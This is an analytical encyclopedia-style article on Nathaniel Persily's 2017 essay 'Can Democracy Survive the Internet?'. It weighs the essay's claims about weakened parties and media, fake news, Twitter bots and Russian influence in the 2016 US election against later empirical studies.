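# Nathaniel Persily's "Can Democracy Survive the Internet?" (2017)

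## The essay and its argument about weakened parties and media

*Can Democracy Survive the Internet?* (2017) is an essay by Nathaniel Persily, a professor at Stanford Law School, on the internet's role in the 2016 US presidential election, in which Donald Trump beat Hillary Clinton. Persily argues that the institutions that once constrained American politics, especially the political parties and the mainstream media, had lost most of their power before Trump ran. Online communication, much of it from people outside any campaign, took their place.

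Persily works on what American lawyers call the law of democracy, which covers voting rights, parties, campaign finance, electoral districts and the running of elections. Courts have used him as an expert on districting plans in six states, according to his Stanford profile, Knight-Hennessy Scholars' *Nathaniel Persily*. He also directed research for the Presidential Commission on Election Administration, which President Obama set up in 2013 to examine problems such as long queues at polling places.

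The essay was the last of five articles in *The 2016 U.S. Election* (2017), the Journal of Democracy's first set of articles on democracy in the United States. The journal usually covered developing and postcommunist countries, and its parent organisation, the National Endowment for Democracy, tries to stay out of domestic party disputes. The editors explained that liberal democracy was weakening in so many places that they could no longer justify leaving out their own country. They went to press eight weeks into the Trump administration and asked how Trump had won, rather than what he might do. Persily wrote his article as part of a book project on the internet's impact on US democracy.

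### The argument

Persily opens by imagining that Clinton had won in 2016. He suggests that analysts would then have written that she perfected the methods of Obama's campaigns, such as microtargeting (sending different messages to small groups of voters picked out by data), and that traditional electioneering was merging with new technology. This sets up a contrast between accounts of 2008 and 2012, which dealt with tools that campaigns used, and Persily's account of 2016, which deals mostly with messages from outside the campaigns. The imagined victory is also a reason for caution about his own essay, because the election result alone is weak evidence of what the internet did. Almost everything that happened online would have been the same had Clinton won, and Trump lost the popular vote.

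Persily argues that the campaign broke down the distinctions observers had relied on between insiders and outsiders, news and entertainment, old and new media, paid advertising and "earned media" (free coverage), and even foreign and domestic communication. He gives the example of Breitbart, a right-wing news site whose chairman was also Trump's chief strategist. Trump retweeted Breitbart's articles, and cable channels reported the tweets, including RT, which the Russian government funds.

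Reduced to its steps, the argument runs like this:

1. In the decades after the Second World War, parties and mainstream media set bounds for US politics.
2. By 2016 these legacy institutions had lost most of their power. The media had been losing ground even before the rise of the internet.
3. Direct appeals from candidates filled the void, together with false news and propaganda, and the politics that did best there was an "unmediated populist nationalism".
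4. A campaign like Trump's could succeed only because the institutions were already weak. It was the latest case of a worldwide trend.

The "only" in the last step applies to the weakness of the institutions. Persily describes the internet as "aiding and abetting" the disruption of parties and media and as shaping what came after, but he never claims that Trump would have lost without it. A reader can therefore accept that weak institutions allowed Trump to win and still doubt that the internet contributed much.

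The evidence for a worldwide trend is thin. Persily lists Italy's Five Star Movement, Iceland's Pirate Party, Rodrigo Duterte's "keyboard army" in the Philippines, Indian prime minister Narendra Modi's 39 million Facebook followers, and the Brexit referendum, where Leave supporters outnumbered opponents seven to one on Twitter. Some of these examples fit badly. The Pirate Party is not nationalist but campaigns for civil liberties and direct democracy, and Modi rose through one of the best-organised parties in the world. The Brexit figure measures Twitter activity and doesn't show whether it changed any votes.

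Persily also gives little history of how the American parties declined. Thomas Edsall traces the decline over a century in *How the Internet Threatens Democracy* (2017), a New York Times column that quoted a draft of the essay some weeks before publication. Civil service rules took away the jobs that parties used to hand out, mass media gave candidates another route to voters, campaign finance law strengthened donors independent of the parties, and direct primaries took the choice of nominees away from party bosses. Edsall also quotes Samuel Issacharoff, a law professor at New York University, who called the parties "hollow vehicles" that put up little resistance to capture by outsiders. In the draft, Persily called Trump's campaign "totally unprecedented" in its breaking of norms. In the published essay, he called that view tempting and "in many ways correct", but qualified it.

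This is good support for the claim that the parties were weak before the internet mattered, but it doesn't explain the timing. Primaries have decided nominations since the 1970s, and for forty years afterwards both parties kept nominating presidents, vice presidents, senators and governors. Something else has to explain why an outsider broke through in 2016. Issacharoff thought the internet was part of the explanation, because social media gave candidates direct access to voters, which they had once needed a party to get. Samuel Greene of King's College London told Edsall that the vulnerability instead had its roots in politics, in voters who no longer saw government as a means to the common good.

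### The Trump campaign's digital operation

In his Journal of Democracy essay, Persily argues that Trump's 2016 digital campaign was a serious operation, although commentators often dismissed it as little more than a Twitter account and some rallies. Insiders suggested that half of the campaign's media budget went to digital media, which, if true, was a sharp break with earlier campaigns. Trump spent less than Clinton overall but more on Facebook.

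Trump's digital operation combined the marketing agency Giles-Parscale, the data firm Cambridge Analytica, and the Republican Party's digital team, which had invested heavily in voter lists since 2012. Brad Parscale, the digital director, was a Texas businessman who had built web pages for Trump's companies and had almost no political experience. Because the campaign started late, it relied on the platforms for expertise. Staff from Google, Facebook and Twitter sat in one room at the digital headquarters in San Antonio and suggested ways to spend the campaign's money. One result was a half-million-dollar banner advertisement on YouTube on election day. Trump also ran his own Facebook Live broadcast of the third debate, which drew more than nine million viewers and raised $9 million.

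Cambridge Analytica drew most of the attention. The firm claimed to have targeted 13.5 million persuadable voters in sixteen battleground states, and the Trump campaign also aimed messages at groups of likely Clinton voters to keep them from turning out. The firm was best known for psychographic profiling, which used data from Facebook profiles to guess people's personalities and fit messages to them. Persily was already doubtful in 2017, reporting that the firm seemed to have used more traditional information to direct Trump's advertising.

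Persily held that the most important digital developments happened outside the campaign organisation, but some of his evidence fits poorly with his premise that the legacy media had lost most of their power. Trump got roughly $2 billion worth of free coverage during the primaries, much of it from those same media. (Persily's *Comprehensive Endnotes* (2017) trace the figure to a New York Times article of 15 March 2016, months before the primaries ended.) That coverage helps to explain how he could win while Clinton outspent him two to one. In August 2016 the Twitter accounts of CNN, CBS, MSNBC and NBC mentioned Trump almost three times as often as Clinton. Persily also quotes a magazine writer's remark that Twitter, for Trump, was "not that different from issuing a press release". The premise holds better if it is narrowed to say that newspapers and broadcasters had lost much of their control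 over what the campaign was about, though they could still reach voters.

### Whether the internet helped Trump

The press took up the essay quickly, mostly as a warning. The Times-Enterprise carried *A scholar asks* (2017), which Dan Balz of the Washington Post wrote after interviewing Persily. Persily said Trump had grasped that it was "more important to swamp the communication environment" than to fight for the truth of any one story. He was "extremely concerned", though he doubted that government should or could regulate the new environment. He said the lack of proof of effects so far was no reason not to worry. In June the public radio programme 1A discussed the essay, and WFDD (2017) listed Persily among the guests.

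Some of the missing evidence is now available, and most of it goes against the idea that the internet won Trump votes directly. In *A note on internet use and the 2016 U.S. presidential election outcome*, Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2018) used face-to-face interviews from the American National Election Studies, a long-running national survey, to compare the Republican share of the vote among people more and less active online in every presidential election from 1996 to 2016. They measured online activity by whether anyone in the household used the internet, whether the respondent had come across campaign news online, and how likely the respondent was to be online, based on age, gender, race, education and region. The table gives the change in the Republican share from 2012 to 2016, in percentage points.

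| Measure of online activity | Less active group | More active group | Gap | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted internet use (bottom and top quarter) | +5.1 | −5.3 | 10.4 | −7 to 28 |
| Actual internet use | +8.1 | −4.2 | 12.3 | −10 to 34 |
| Met campaign news online | +1.4 | −4.8 | 6.2 | −5 to 17 |

On every measure, Trump did better than Mitt Romney, the 2012 Republican candidate, among less connected people and worse among more connected people. The intervals are wide and all include zero, so the survey cannot establish that the internet hurt him. The estimates also change considerably with small choices in the analysis. When the researchers dropped gender, which adds almost nothing to the prediction of internet use, the gap rose from 10.4 to 16.5 points and its interval no longer included zero.

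Boxell and colleagues spell out three assumptions needed to conclude from these numbers that the internet gave Trump no advantage. The internet must affect only the people who use it, it must affect them all alike, and nothing else can have changed the gap between the groups. The first assumption is weak here because the internet can influence people who never go online if television rebroadcasts what starts on social media, which is how Persily describes Trump's tweets working. The study therefore bears on direct online appeals to voters but provides little evidence about online messages that reach them through cable news.

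In *The Effect of Social Media on Elections*, Fujiwara, Müller and Schwarz (2023) use a stronger design to study a narrower question, whether counties with more Twitter users voted differently in 2016. Twitter first became popular at South by Southwest, a festival in Texas, in March 2007. Counties where more of the festival's followers joined Twitter that month kept a lead in Twitter use for years. After controlling for geography and earlier interest in the festival, the researchers found no relation between this early lead and how counties had voted in elections going back to 1924. They could therefore treat the lead as close to accidental when they compared how counties voted in 2016.

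Researchers found that a 10 percent increase in a county's Twitter users lowered Trump's vote share by 0.2 percentage points in both 2016 and 2020. They found no such effect on Republicans running for Congress, or in presidential elections before 2016. Survey data suggest that independents and moderates moved to Clinton. The researchers offer two compatible explanations: Trump's tweets put moderates off, and political content on Twitter leaned Democratic.

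Twitter also lowered Trump's vote in the 2016 primaries. This matters for Persily's argument because a strong party might have stopped Trump in the primaries, and Twitter did not get him past the party by winning over its users. However, the study compares counties with one another, so it cannot detect anything Twitter did to the whole country at once, such as setting the agenda for national television. It also does not cover Facebook, where Parscale spent much of his money. Fujiwara and colleagues cite an unpublished 2019 study by Rotesi that reached a different result. It used the moves of basketball players with Twitter accounts between teams and found that social media reduced the Democratic vote.

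### Right-wing media as a rival explanation

Benkler, Faris and Roberts give the fullest alternative to Persily's account in *Network Propaganda* (2018), whose fourth part has the same title as his essay. Working at Harvard, they collected just under four million political stories from more than 40,000 online sources, from the spring of 2015 to early 2018. They mapped which sites linked to which, and which sites the same Twitter users shared on the same day. They classified each site by whether the people sharing it had retweeted Clinton or Trump.

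The maps showed that sites from the left to the centre formed one connected system around the Washington Post, the New York Times and CNN, while sites on the right clustered around Breitbart and Fox News and had almost no overlap with the rest. Benkler and colleagues attribute the difference to incentives. In the larger system, outlets that still follow journalistic norms check one another, so false stories tend not to last. On the right, audiences and outlets reward whatever confirms the group's identity, so false stories spread. Benkler and colleagues date this pattern to the rise of Rush Limbaugh's talk radio show in 1988 and then of Fox News, well before social media. They conclude that "the culprit was not technology". They also think it highly unlikely that Cambridge Analytica's psychographic advertising made a difference in 2016.

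The book contradicts Persily most directly on the state of the mainstream media. Some 5,100 other sources linked to the Washington Post during the election period, against 1,990 for Breitbart. Yochai Benkler told the Harvard Gazette that professional mainstream media, both centrist and right-wing, was "the scaffolding on which everything else is built". But link counts measure an outlet's standing among publishers, and an outlet can keep that standing while others decide what it covers. The book's own evidence shows that this happened. Large outlets' coverage of Clinton focused on her emails and her family's foundation, while their coverage of Trump, even when hostile, carried his issues of immigration, jobs and trade. In both accounts, the legacy media spread a message they did not choose, though the accounts differ on where it came from.

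Benkler and colleagues are even closer to Persily on the Republican Party. They think Trump found a political and media landscape "ripe for takeover", which is nearly Persily's claim that such a campaign needed weak institutions. They disagree with him about what had weakened those institutions, and whether the cause was general or specific to the American right. Their book uses Germany as a counterexample to a single worldwide cause. Germans use the same platforms but trust their public broadcasters, and Benkler and colleagues think this trust probably helped to keep Russian propaganda marginal in the 2017 election. Their data are all American, so the comparison is only an illustration. If it holds, it favours Persily's emphasis on institutions over his suggestion that the internet age has a politics of its own.

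## Speed, virality and false news

Persily's suggestion that the internet age has a politics of its own depends on how messages travel online, and he stresses their speed and virality. Speed is how fast a false story spreads before anyone contradicts it. Virality is spread through users passing a message on, so that its popularity determines how many people see it. A television network can broadcast an error to millions of people within a minute without the error being viral, while a chain letter is viral but slow. In the Journal of Democracy essay, Persily argues that whatever power fake news has depends on both speed and virality.

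### Popularity in place of editors

Persily calls virality "the coin of the campaign realm". Candidates who can generate shares, likes and followers have an advantage. He grants that enthusiasm has always helped candidates, but he thinks the internet adds a premium on messages that appeal to outrage or otherwise grab attention.

Persily explains the mechanism more fully in *The Internet's Challenge to Democracy*, a draft from about two years after the election. Newspaper editors and television producers also cared about popularity, but they had to guess at it and weighed it against other considerations, such as whether the public ought to know something. Online, other users in effect vote on a story before the reader sees it, and the platforms' ranking software takes those votes into account. To spread, a message therefore has to make people want to forward it. Persily cites research showing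 that people are more likely to share articles and videos that provoke anger or other strong emotions.

Persily reports that over three weeks in mid-2016, users retweeted Trump more than three times as often as Clinton, although by election day he had only 30 percent more Twitter followers (thirteen million against ten million). So something besides the size of his audience was spreading his messages, but the figures don't show that it was outrage. The attention didn't necessarily win him votes either, since the county study by Fujiwara, Müller and Schwarz found that Twitter use lowered his share of the vote.

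Speed matters more in elections than elsewhere, according to the later draft, because everyone knows the election date in advance. Someone who wants to deceive voters can release a story in the last few days and leave no time for an answer, while in most disputes there are weeks to spread a correction. An online correction also usually can't follow the same path from user to user as the lie, so it reaches fewer people and often different ones. Persily admits that campaigns worried about "October surprises" long before the internet.

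Voters could check a late story themselves, but looking up a false story online can make people more likely to believe it, according to *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*. In one of the study's trials, 1,677 Americans judged popular articles less than 72 hours old, and the researchers told one group to search Google first.

### Four kinds of fake news

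Persily divides fake news into satire, such as The Onion; falsehood for profit, which is meant to earn advertising money; political propaganda, which is deliberate misinformation meant to change attitudes to an issue or a candidate; and reckless reporting, which he never defines. He wanted to stop people from using the term for anything they objected to. The closest the essay comes to an example of reckless reporting is the posts on six strongly partisan Facebook pages that BuzzFeed analyzed. On the three right-wing pages, 38 percent of posts were mostly false or mixed truth with falsehood, compared with 19 percent on the three left-wing pages.

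The clearest case of falsehood for profit comes from Veles, a town in Macedonia that produced close to 140 websites on American politics, many of them run by teenagers. More outrageous stories attracted more visitors, and Google's advertising system paid the teenagers for clicks. A story that Clinton was about to be indicted drew more than 140,000 shares, reactions and comments on Facebook. The economists Allcott and Gentzkow (2017), in *Social Media and Fake News in the 2016 Election*, report that the teenagers wrote stories favouring both candidates and earned tens of thousands of dollars. Their motive was money, but the indictment story misled voters who believed it just as propaganda would have.

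Pizzagate was a rumour that Clinton and her campaign chairman, John Podesta, were involved in a child sex ring linked to a pizza parlour in Washington. Michael Flynn Jr., whose father was about to become Trump's national security adviser, tweeted about it. A man who believed the rumour went to the restaurant and fired a rifle, but hurt nobody. Persily says that propaganda can overlap with conspiracy theories, but Pizzagate is hard to classify because his definition of propaganda requires deliberate deception, and many people who pass on a conspiracy theory believe it. The shooting took place in December 2016, after the election, so a study of votes would not measure this harm.

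The overlap is clearest in the stories that the Trump campaign passed on. Trump retweeted a false story suggesting that he had more blue-collar support than any candidate since Franklin Roosevelt. His son Eric and his aides Kellyanne Conway and Corey Lewandowski all retweeted an article claiming that Clinton had hired people to disrupt Trump's rallies. The article came from abcnews.com.co, a site made to look like ABC News. Paul Horner, a hoax writer quoted in the first version of Allcott and Gentzkow's paper, later said that he had invented a story about a paid protester and placed a fake advertisement to support it. Horner wrote for profit and claimed to oppose Trump, but a story like his worked as propaganda once the campaign repeated it, and people who repeated it without checking were at least reckless.

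Persily's categories describe the motives of people who make or repeat a story, so one story can fall into several categories as it spreads. This limits the categories' use for measuring effects on voters, but knowing the motive helps in choosing a remedy. Cutting off advertising income, as Google and Facebook tried to do after the election, can discourage the teenagers in Veles but not people who spread Pizzagate because they believe it.

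### BuzzFeed's count

Persily's main figure for the reach of false stories comes from BuzzFeed News' *Viral Fake Election News Outperformed Real News on Facebook*, published eight days after the election. BuzzFeed counted Facebook engagements (shares, reactions and comments) from August to election day. The twenty most successful false election stories drew 8,711,000 engagements, while the twenty most successful election stories from 19 major news sites drew 7,367,000. Seventeen of the twenty false stories favoured Trump or attacked Clinton.

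The comparison is easy to over-read because it covers only the top twenty stories on each side. A Facebook spokesman replied that such stories were a tiny fraction of what people saw. The comparison also counts engagements rather than readers, and a comment calling a story a lie counts as much as one agreeing with it. BuzzFeed itself thought the major sites had probably received more visits. The major sites were also well ahead on engagement in the two earlier three-month periods BuzzFeed examined.

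The count is quite good evidence of virality, though. Ending the Fed, a site registered only in March 2016 and run by a 24-year-old Romanian, produced four of the ten biggest false stories, including one claiming that Pope Francis had endorsed Trump. Those four drew about 2,953,000 engagements, more than the four biggest election stories from the Washington Post. The site had no reputation or established audience, and under the older system a newspaper or broadcaster would have had to repeat its stories before they reached so many people.

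### The placebo headlines

Allcott and Gentzkow asked how many people had seen false news stories. They collected 156 election stories that fact-checkers or BuzzFeed had identified as false. The 115 pro-Trump stories had been shared on Facebook about 30 million times, and the 41 pro-Clinton stories 7.6 million times. Three weeks after the election, they surveyed 1,208 American adults online, showed each person 15 headlines, and asked whether they remembered seeing each one and whether they had believed it.

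Some of the headlines were placebos, fake headlines the researchers had invented, which had never circulated. About 15 percent of people said they had seen the average fake story that had actually circulated, and about 14 percent said they had seen the average placebo. For both kinds, about 8 percent said they had seen the headline and believed it. People evidently think they remember a headline if it sounds plausible, so without the placebos the survey would have overstated exposure roughly tenfold.

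Before rounding, the two recall rates differed by 1.2 percentage points, and the researchers could rule out a difference above 2.9 points. Persily's statement that 1.2 percent of the population saw the average fake headline comes from this 1.2-point difference. It is an estimate of how many people saw a headline and still remembered it weeks later, so it leaves out those who saw one and forgot it.

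Persily also took the matching 8 percent figures to mean that fake stories "rarely convinced voters of anything", but the placebo comparison can't support that conclusion. If only about one person in a hundred had seen a story and remembered it, a story that convinced all of them would have raised the 8 percent by only about one point, which a survey of this size could hardly detect. The result is evidence that few people remembered seeing the stories, but it is weak evidence of how persuasive the stories were to people who saw them.

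Allcott and Gentzkow estimated total exposure in three ways, and the results are reasonably close.

| Basis of the estimate | Calculation | Fake stories per adult |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook shares | 38 million shares, at most 20 page visits per share | about 3 |
| Web traffic | 159 million visits to 65 fake news sites in one month | 0.64 |
| Survey recall | 1.2 percent per average story, scaled up to 38 million shares | 1.14 |

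The web traffic figure counts every visit to those sites, although only about 55 percent of their articles were false. None of the three figures includes people who saw a headline in their Facebook feed, didn't click on it and later forgot it.

Persily reports that one fake article would have needed the persuasive effect of 36 television campaign advertisements to change the election result. This figure appeared in the abstract of the January 2017 version of the study he cites. It rests on a simple model in which every remembered story has the same chance of winning over a voter and the effects add up evenly across the country. To change the result, that chance would have had to be about 0.7 percent per story. Under other assumptions, the equivalent fell as low as 13 advertisements.

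By the revision of April 2017, the month Persily's essay appeared, Allcott and Gentzkow had removed the line from the abstract. In the published version's more modest calculation, one extra television advertisement moves vote shares by about 0.02 percentage points. If a fake story is about as persuasive as an advertisement, all the stories in the database together moved vote shares by hundredths of a point, much less than Trump's margins in the deciding states. But they add that a story such as the pope's endorsement could be far more persuasive than an advertisement, and they take no position on whether fake news decided the election.

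Their definition is also narrower than Persily's. It leaves out conspiracy theories such as Pizzagate, false statements by politicians, and reports that are slanted but not outright false, so it excludes most reckless reporting. People who saw few fabricated articles could therefore still have seen a good deal of the other material that worried him.

### Cynicism and confusion

Persily accepted that nobody yet knew how large the effect of fake news had been. He responded to low estimates by arguing that false stories can do harm without changing anyone's preferred candidate. They might make voters cynical about the candidates and the election, so that fewer vote. They might also create what he called a "blanket of fog" over real news, which leaves people less able to choose based on facts.

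John Samples, at the libertarian Cato Institute, replied to the first point. He allowed that turnout might otherwise have been higher, but noted that it was about the same as in 2008 and 2012, the elections that optimists had cited as proof that the internet helps democracy. His reply is fair if the claim is that participation collapsed generally. It is weaker if the claim is that turnout fell in particular groups, because national turnout would hide this if other groups voted more. The Trump campaign was trying to lower turnout among likely Clinton voters, though with its own advertising and not necessarily with false stories.

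The survey by Allcott and Gentzkow checks more directly for cynicism. People who named social media as their most important source of election news were more likely than others to believe both false and true headlines, which looks more like credulity than cynicism. This is only a correlation, and credulous people may prefer social media.

People can vote in normal numbers and still be badly informed, so turnout does not show whether false news misled them. On this point Samples argued from principle that lies have always troubled democracies and that the First Amendment leaves it to voters to decide what is true. He acknowledged that Persily had not proposed censorship, but feared that accounts like Persily's would encourage others to demand it.

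### Later measurements

Two large studies of Twitter have since tested the claims about speed and virality, and their findings seem at first to disagree. In *The spread of true and false news online*, Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018) followed about 126,000 cascades from 2006 to 2017. A cascade is an unbroken chain of retweets from one original tweet, and its depth is the number of steps in the chain. Each cascade carried a claim that at least one of six fact-checking organisations had investigated.

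False claims spread more than true ones on every measure. True claims took about six times as long to reach 1,500 people and rarely reached more than 1,000, while the top one percent of false cascades reached between 1,000 and 100,000. False political news spread furthest of all. Persily writes in a later draft that falsehoods travel about ten times as fast as true stories, but that figure comes from an odd comparison between the time false claims took to reach a depth of 19 and the time true claims took to reach a depth of 10. True claims took 20 times as long as false ones to reach a depth of 10.

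The people who spread false claims had fewer followers than those who spread true ones, which supports Persily's view that reach no longer depends on the speaker's standing. Even after the researchers controlled for such differences, users were 70 percent more likely to retweet a false claim than a true one. Vosoughi and colleagues think novelty is part of the reason. False claims differed more from what users had seen in the previous 60 days, and replies to them expressed more surprise and disgust. The outrage Persily emphasizes is therefore only part of the explanation. Bots don't explain the gap, because they sped up true and false claims about equally.

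The study's true claims were mostly rumours that someone had thought worth checking, so it doesn't show that false stories spread faster than ordinary reporting. The researchers got nearly identical results when they repeated the analysis on 13,240 cascades that no fact-checker had examined, but those were rumours too.

In *Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election*, Grinberg, Joseph and colleagues (2019) matched 16,442 Twitter accounts to voter registration records. They estimated what appeared in each person's feed between August and December 2016 based on the accounts that person followed. They classified fake news sources by website, not by article.

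One percent of the panel, about 164 accounts, received 80 percent of all content from fake news sources, and 0.1 percent, about 16 accounts, did nearly 80 percent of the sharing. The typical heavy sharer tweeted 71 times a day, compared with once every ten days for the typical panel member, and some of these heavy-sharing accounts were probably partly automated. Excluding the heaviest users, fake news sources supplied 1.18 percent of the political links in an average person's feed. That person saw perhaps ten links from fake news sources in the last month of the campaign.

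When a source matched people's politics, they were no more likely to share its links if the source was fake than if it was real. Grinberg and colleagues concluded that fake news may not be more viral than real news. This is compatible with the findings of Vosoughi and colleagues, because a few false claims can spread very far while most of what fake news sites publish hardly spreads.

Other data suggest a small, willing audience. Grinberg and colleagues cite early figures from Guess, Nyhan and Reifler, who recorded Americans' web browsing. In the last weeks before the 2016 election, 27 percent of people visited a fake news site, but such visits were only 2.6 percent of visits to hard news sites, and the most conservative tenth of the sample made 60 percent of the fake news visits. *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search* found a similar pattern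 in search engines. In one of its samples, 93 percent of searches aimed at reaching an unreliable site led to a visit, compared with 0.3 percent of all other searches.

People in that audience can be heavily exposed. In *Neutral bots probe political bias on social media*, test accounts on Twitter that began by following Breitbart ended up with feeds in which almost 15 percent of links came from low-credibility sources. The figure is rough because there were only three such accounts, but it is more than ten times the average that Grinberg and colleagues found, although the two studies used different lists of sources.

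Whether fake news appears to be growing can depend on which list of sites is used to count it. *The scale of Facebook's problem depends upon how fake news is classified* (2020) repeated BuzzFeed's count for the 2020 campaign. The problem had worsened since 2016 under BuzzFeed's broad definition, which includes strongly partisan sites, but was much smaller under a stricter definition, closer to the one Facebook uses for "false news".

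## Anonymity, bots and foreign influence

Persily also worries about anonymity, because voters who can't tell where a message comes from can't take its source into account. In his later draft, he separates three things the internet can hide about a speaker: identity, location, and whether the speaker is human. A whistleblower usually needs to hide only their name. A Russian government employee posing as a voter in Ohio also hides their country, and someone who runs a thousand automated accounts hides that the apparent supporters aren't real people.

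This separation is useful when choosing a remedy. A platform could label automated accounts, for example, without revealing any dissident's name.

### The case for and against anonymous speech

Persily takes the benefits of anonymity seriously. The men who wrote The Federalist Papers to defend the US Constitution signed them "Publius". Civil rights groups depended on keeping their members' names secret, because exposure could put lives at risk. Dissidents under authoritarian governments need anonymity to organise protests, and people with suicidal thoughts or questions about their sexuality need it to look for help.

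Anonymity also protects people who threaten journalists, harass others over race or sex, or campaign secretly for a foreign government. Threats can frighten other people out of speaking, so protecting an anonymous speaker sometimes reduces the total amount of speech.

One objection is that readers can judge a claim on its merits and trust it less if it is unsigned. Persily replies that online experience doesn't support this view, at least in its strong form. His reply is more convincing about impostors than about nameless speakers, because readers who can be careful with an unsigned claim have no reason to distrust a plausible false name. Persily also admits that many people spread lies and hatred under their own names. Trump and his aides, for example, retweeted false stories in 2016.

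### Bots, trolls and cyborgs

A bot is an automated account, while a troll is a person who posts to provoke or deceive, sometimes for government pay. Persily calls people who directly orchestrate bots "cyborgs." Some bots are harmless, such as those that post news. In politics, bots can make a hashtag look popular by repeating it, or inflate a candidate's follower count. The platforms' ranking software may then show the message to more people.

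Persily reports that bots produced about a fifth of all election tweets between 16 September and 21 October 2016. He adds that pro-Trump bots produced about four times as many tweets as pro-Clinton bots across the three presidential debates, and seven times as many in the last one. He thinks bots completed the breakdown of the old categories of campaigning, because voters could not tell who was behind a message or whether a person had written it.

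For the first figure, Persily's endnotes cite *How Twitter bots affected the US presidential campaign*, an article by Emilio Ferrara, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, and the study behind it. The researchers collected 20.7 million tweets from about 2.8 million accounts over five weeks, with some gaps. They used BotOrNot, a program that scores an account on more than a thousand features, including how often it posts, how much of its output is retweets, and whether it still has the default profile. They counted an account as a bot if it scored above 50 percent.

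Because Twitter limited requests for data, the researchers scored only the 50,000 most active accounts. They labelled 7,183 of these as likely bots, which had posted 2.3 million tweets, or 11 percent of the collection. By extrapolating to the accounts they had not scored, they estimated that bots posted 19 percent of the tweets, which is Persily's "fifth". This extrapolation is doubtful because heavy posting is one sign of a bot, so the less active accounts probably included a smaller share of bots.

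The debate figures come from a much simpler test. Kollanyi, Howard and Woolley (2016), in *Bots and Automation over Twitter during the Third U.S. Presidential Debate*, called an account "highly automated" if it posted at least 50 times a day, which meant 200 or more tweets with a debate hashtag over their four days of data. They sorted tweets into camps by hashtag, so a tweet with only #Trump counted as pro-Trump regardless of its content. The table shows where the seven-to-one ratio comes from. The last row multiplies the two rows above it.

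| Third debate, 19–22 October 2016 | Pro-Trump | Pro-Clinton | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tweets | 2,825,092 | 628,191 | 4.5 |
| Share from highly automated accounts | 36.1% | 23.5% | 1.5 |
| Tweets from highly automated accounts | about 1,020,000 | about 148,000 | 6.9 |

Most of the gap exists because there were more pro-Trump tweets overall. If the two sides had been equally automated, the ratio would still have been 4.5 to one. Similarly, in the Southern California data, BotOrNot labelled 11 percent of clearly pro-Trump accounts as bots, compared with 8 percent of clearly pro-Clinton accounts. Trump's side did use more automation, but a reader of the essay could easily think the difference was much larger than it was.

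Other researchers later criticised methods like these for mistaking people for bots. Kollanyi and colleagues had warned that very active people could reach 50 posts a day and that not all of their highly automated accounts were bots, although they sometimes called the whole group "bots", as Persily does. The typical heavy sharer of fake news in Grinberg and colleagues' panel of registered voters posted more than 50 times a day. BotOrNot's developers reported accuracy above 95 percent, but even a small error rate mislabels many people when most accounts belong to people. If the program had wrongly flagged 5 percent of the people it scored, about 2,000 of the 7,183 "bots" would have been human. Both methods can also miss bots that post rarely. Samuel Woolley, who co-wrote the debate study, later noted that people still argue about what counts as a bot (Woolley, in *Bots and Computational Propaganda*).

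The number of tweets is also a poor measure of influence. In the Southern California data, people replied to other people about ten times as often as they replied to bots, but they retweeted bots and people at similar rates. Bots may therefore have helped messages spread. The researchers could not determine who ran the bots, so their figures are not evidence of foreign involvement.

### The sovereignty argument

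Persily's concern about foreign involvement is that it "undercuts the sovereignty of a nation's elections". The 2017 essay asserts this with little argument, but his later work supplies most of the missing premises:

1. An election belongs to a country's own voters, so their government must have some minimal control over what outsiders do to influence them.
2. Online anonymity hides a speaker's location, so a foreign government can pose as ordinary citizens without sending anyone abroad.
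3. A government can't control foreign campaigning if nobody can recognise it as foreign.
4. An open internet therefore weakens a country's control over its own elections.

Persily states the first premise most clearly in the published 2019 version of the draft, where he admits that democracies have had mixed success in keeping out foreign influence. Foreign powers dropped leaflets and secretly backed candidates long before the internet. The internet has mainly made such interference cheaper and easier to hide.

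The first premise is also the easiest to dispute. Voters may want to know what an allied government thinks of a candidate, and a foreign newspaper that endorses one takes nothing from them. The premise is more plausible if it covers only foreigners who pretend to be citizens. But RT and Sputnik, the Russian state outlets that Persily counts as part of the problem, publish under their own names, so the narrower premise leaves them out. A version broad enough to include them could also justify blocking foreign news. Persily is aware of this risk, since he notes that China's closed internet appeals to governments that feel "invaded" by American platforms.

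### What was known in 2017 and what came later

Persily relied mainly on a US intelligence report of 6 January 2017 for his account of Russia's role. The report, *Background to Assessing Russian Activities and Intentions in Recent US Elections* (2017), was the declassified version of a highly classified assessment, and the agencies withheld much of their evidence to protect their sources. They concluded that Russia had used hacking, state media and paid trolls against Clinton. According to the key judgments reprinted in OODA Loop's *Assessing Russian Activities and Intentions in Recent US Elections*, Russian intelligence had also gained access to parts of several state or local electoral boards, but not to systems that count votes.

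The public evidence about trolls was thin. The passage Persily quotes from the intelligence agencies' report relies on a journalist's claim that accounts apparently tied to Russia's professional trolls had begun supporting Trump by December 2015. The agencies did not estimate how Russian activity affected the election result, according to the text reproduced in The Black Vault's *Assessing Russian Activities and Intentions in Recent US Elections* (2017). Persily wrote that we would "never know for certain" how much of the campaign's social media traffic came from abroad.

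Much more about Russia's online activity became public after the essay appeared. In October 2017, Facebook told a Senate committee that 126 million of its users could have seen Russian content over two years. Twitter reported 288 million views of tweets from Russian accounts in the roughly ten weeks around the election. Ferrara reports that in February 2018 a grand jury led by special counsel Robert Mueller indicted 13 Russians for, among other things, using social media accounts to influence the election debate. The case centred on the Internet Research Agency, an organisation closely linked to the Russian government whose staff posed as Americans online. The Senate Intelligence Committee published a volume on Russia's use of social media in 2019.

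These disclosures confirmed Persily's claim that foreign agents had posed as American voters, and revealed a scale he could not have documented in April 2017. They don't show how many votes the agents changed. The company figures are easy to misread because Facebook's figure counts people who might have seen a post, while Twitter's counts views, including repeated views by the same person.

### Did the Russian accounts change minds?

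The best evidence on this question comes from *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023), which linked survey answers from 1,496 American Twitter users to the posts in their feeds. The polling firm YouGov interviewed these users in April 2016 and again just before the election, and later asked how they had voted. The researchers collected 1.2 billion posts from the accounts these people followed and picked out those from accounts that Twitter had identified as Russian. They then tested whether people with more Russian posts in their feeds changed their views or their choice of candidate more than others did.

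By the researchers' rough estimate, about 32 million Americans could have seen at least one such post. But one percent of the sample accounted for 70 percent of the exposure, and ten percent accounted for 98 percent. In the last month of the campaign, the average person's feed contained about 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many Russian posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents did. Most Russian posts arrived through retweets by ordinary users, who may not have known where the posts came from.

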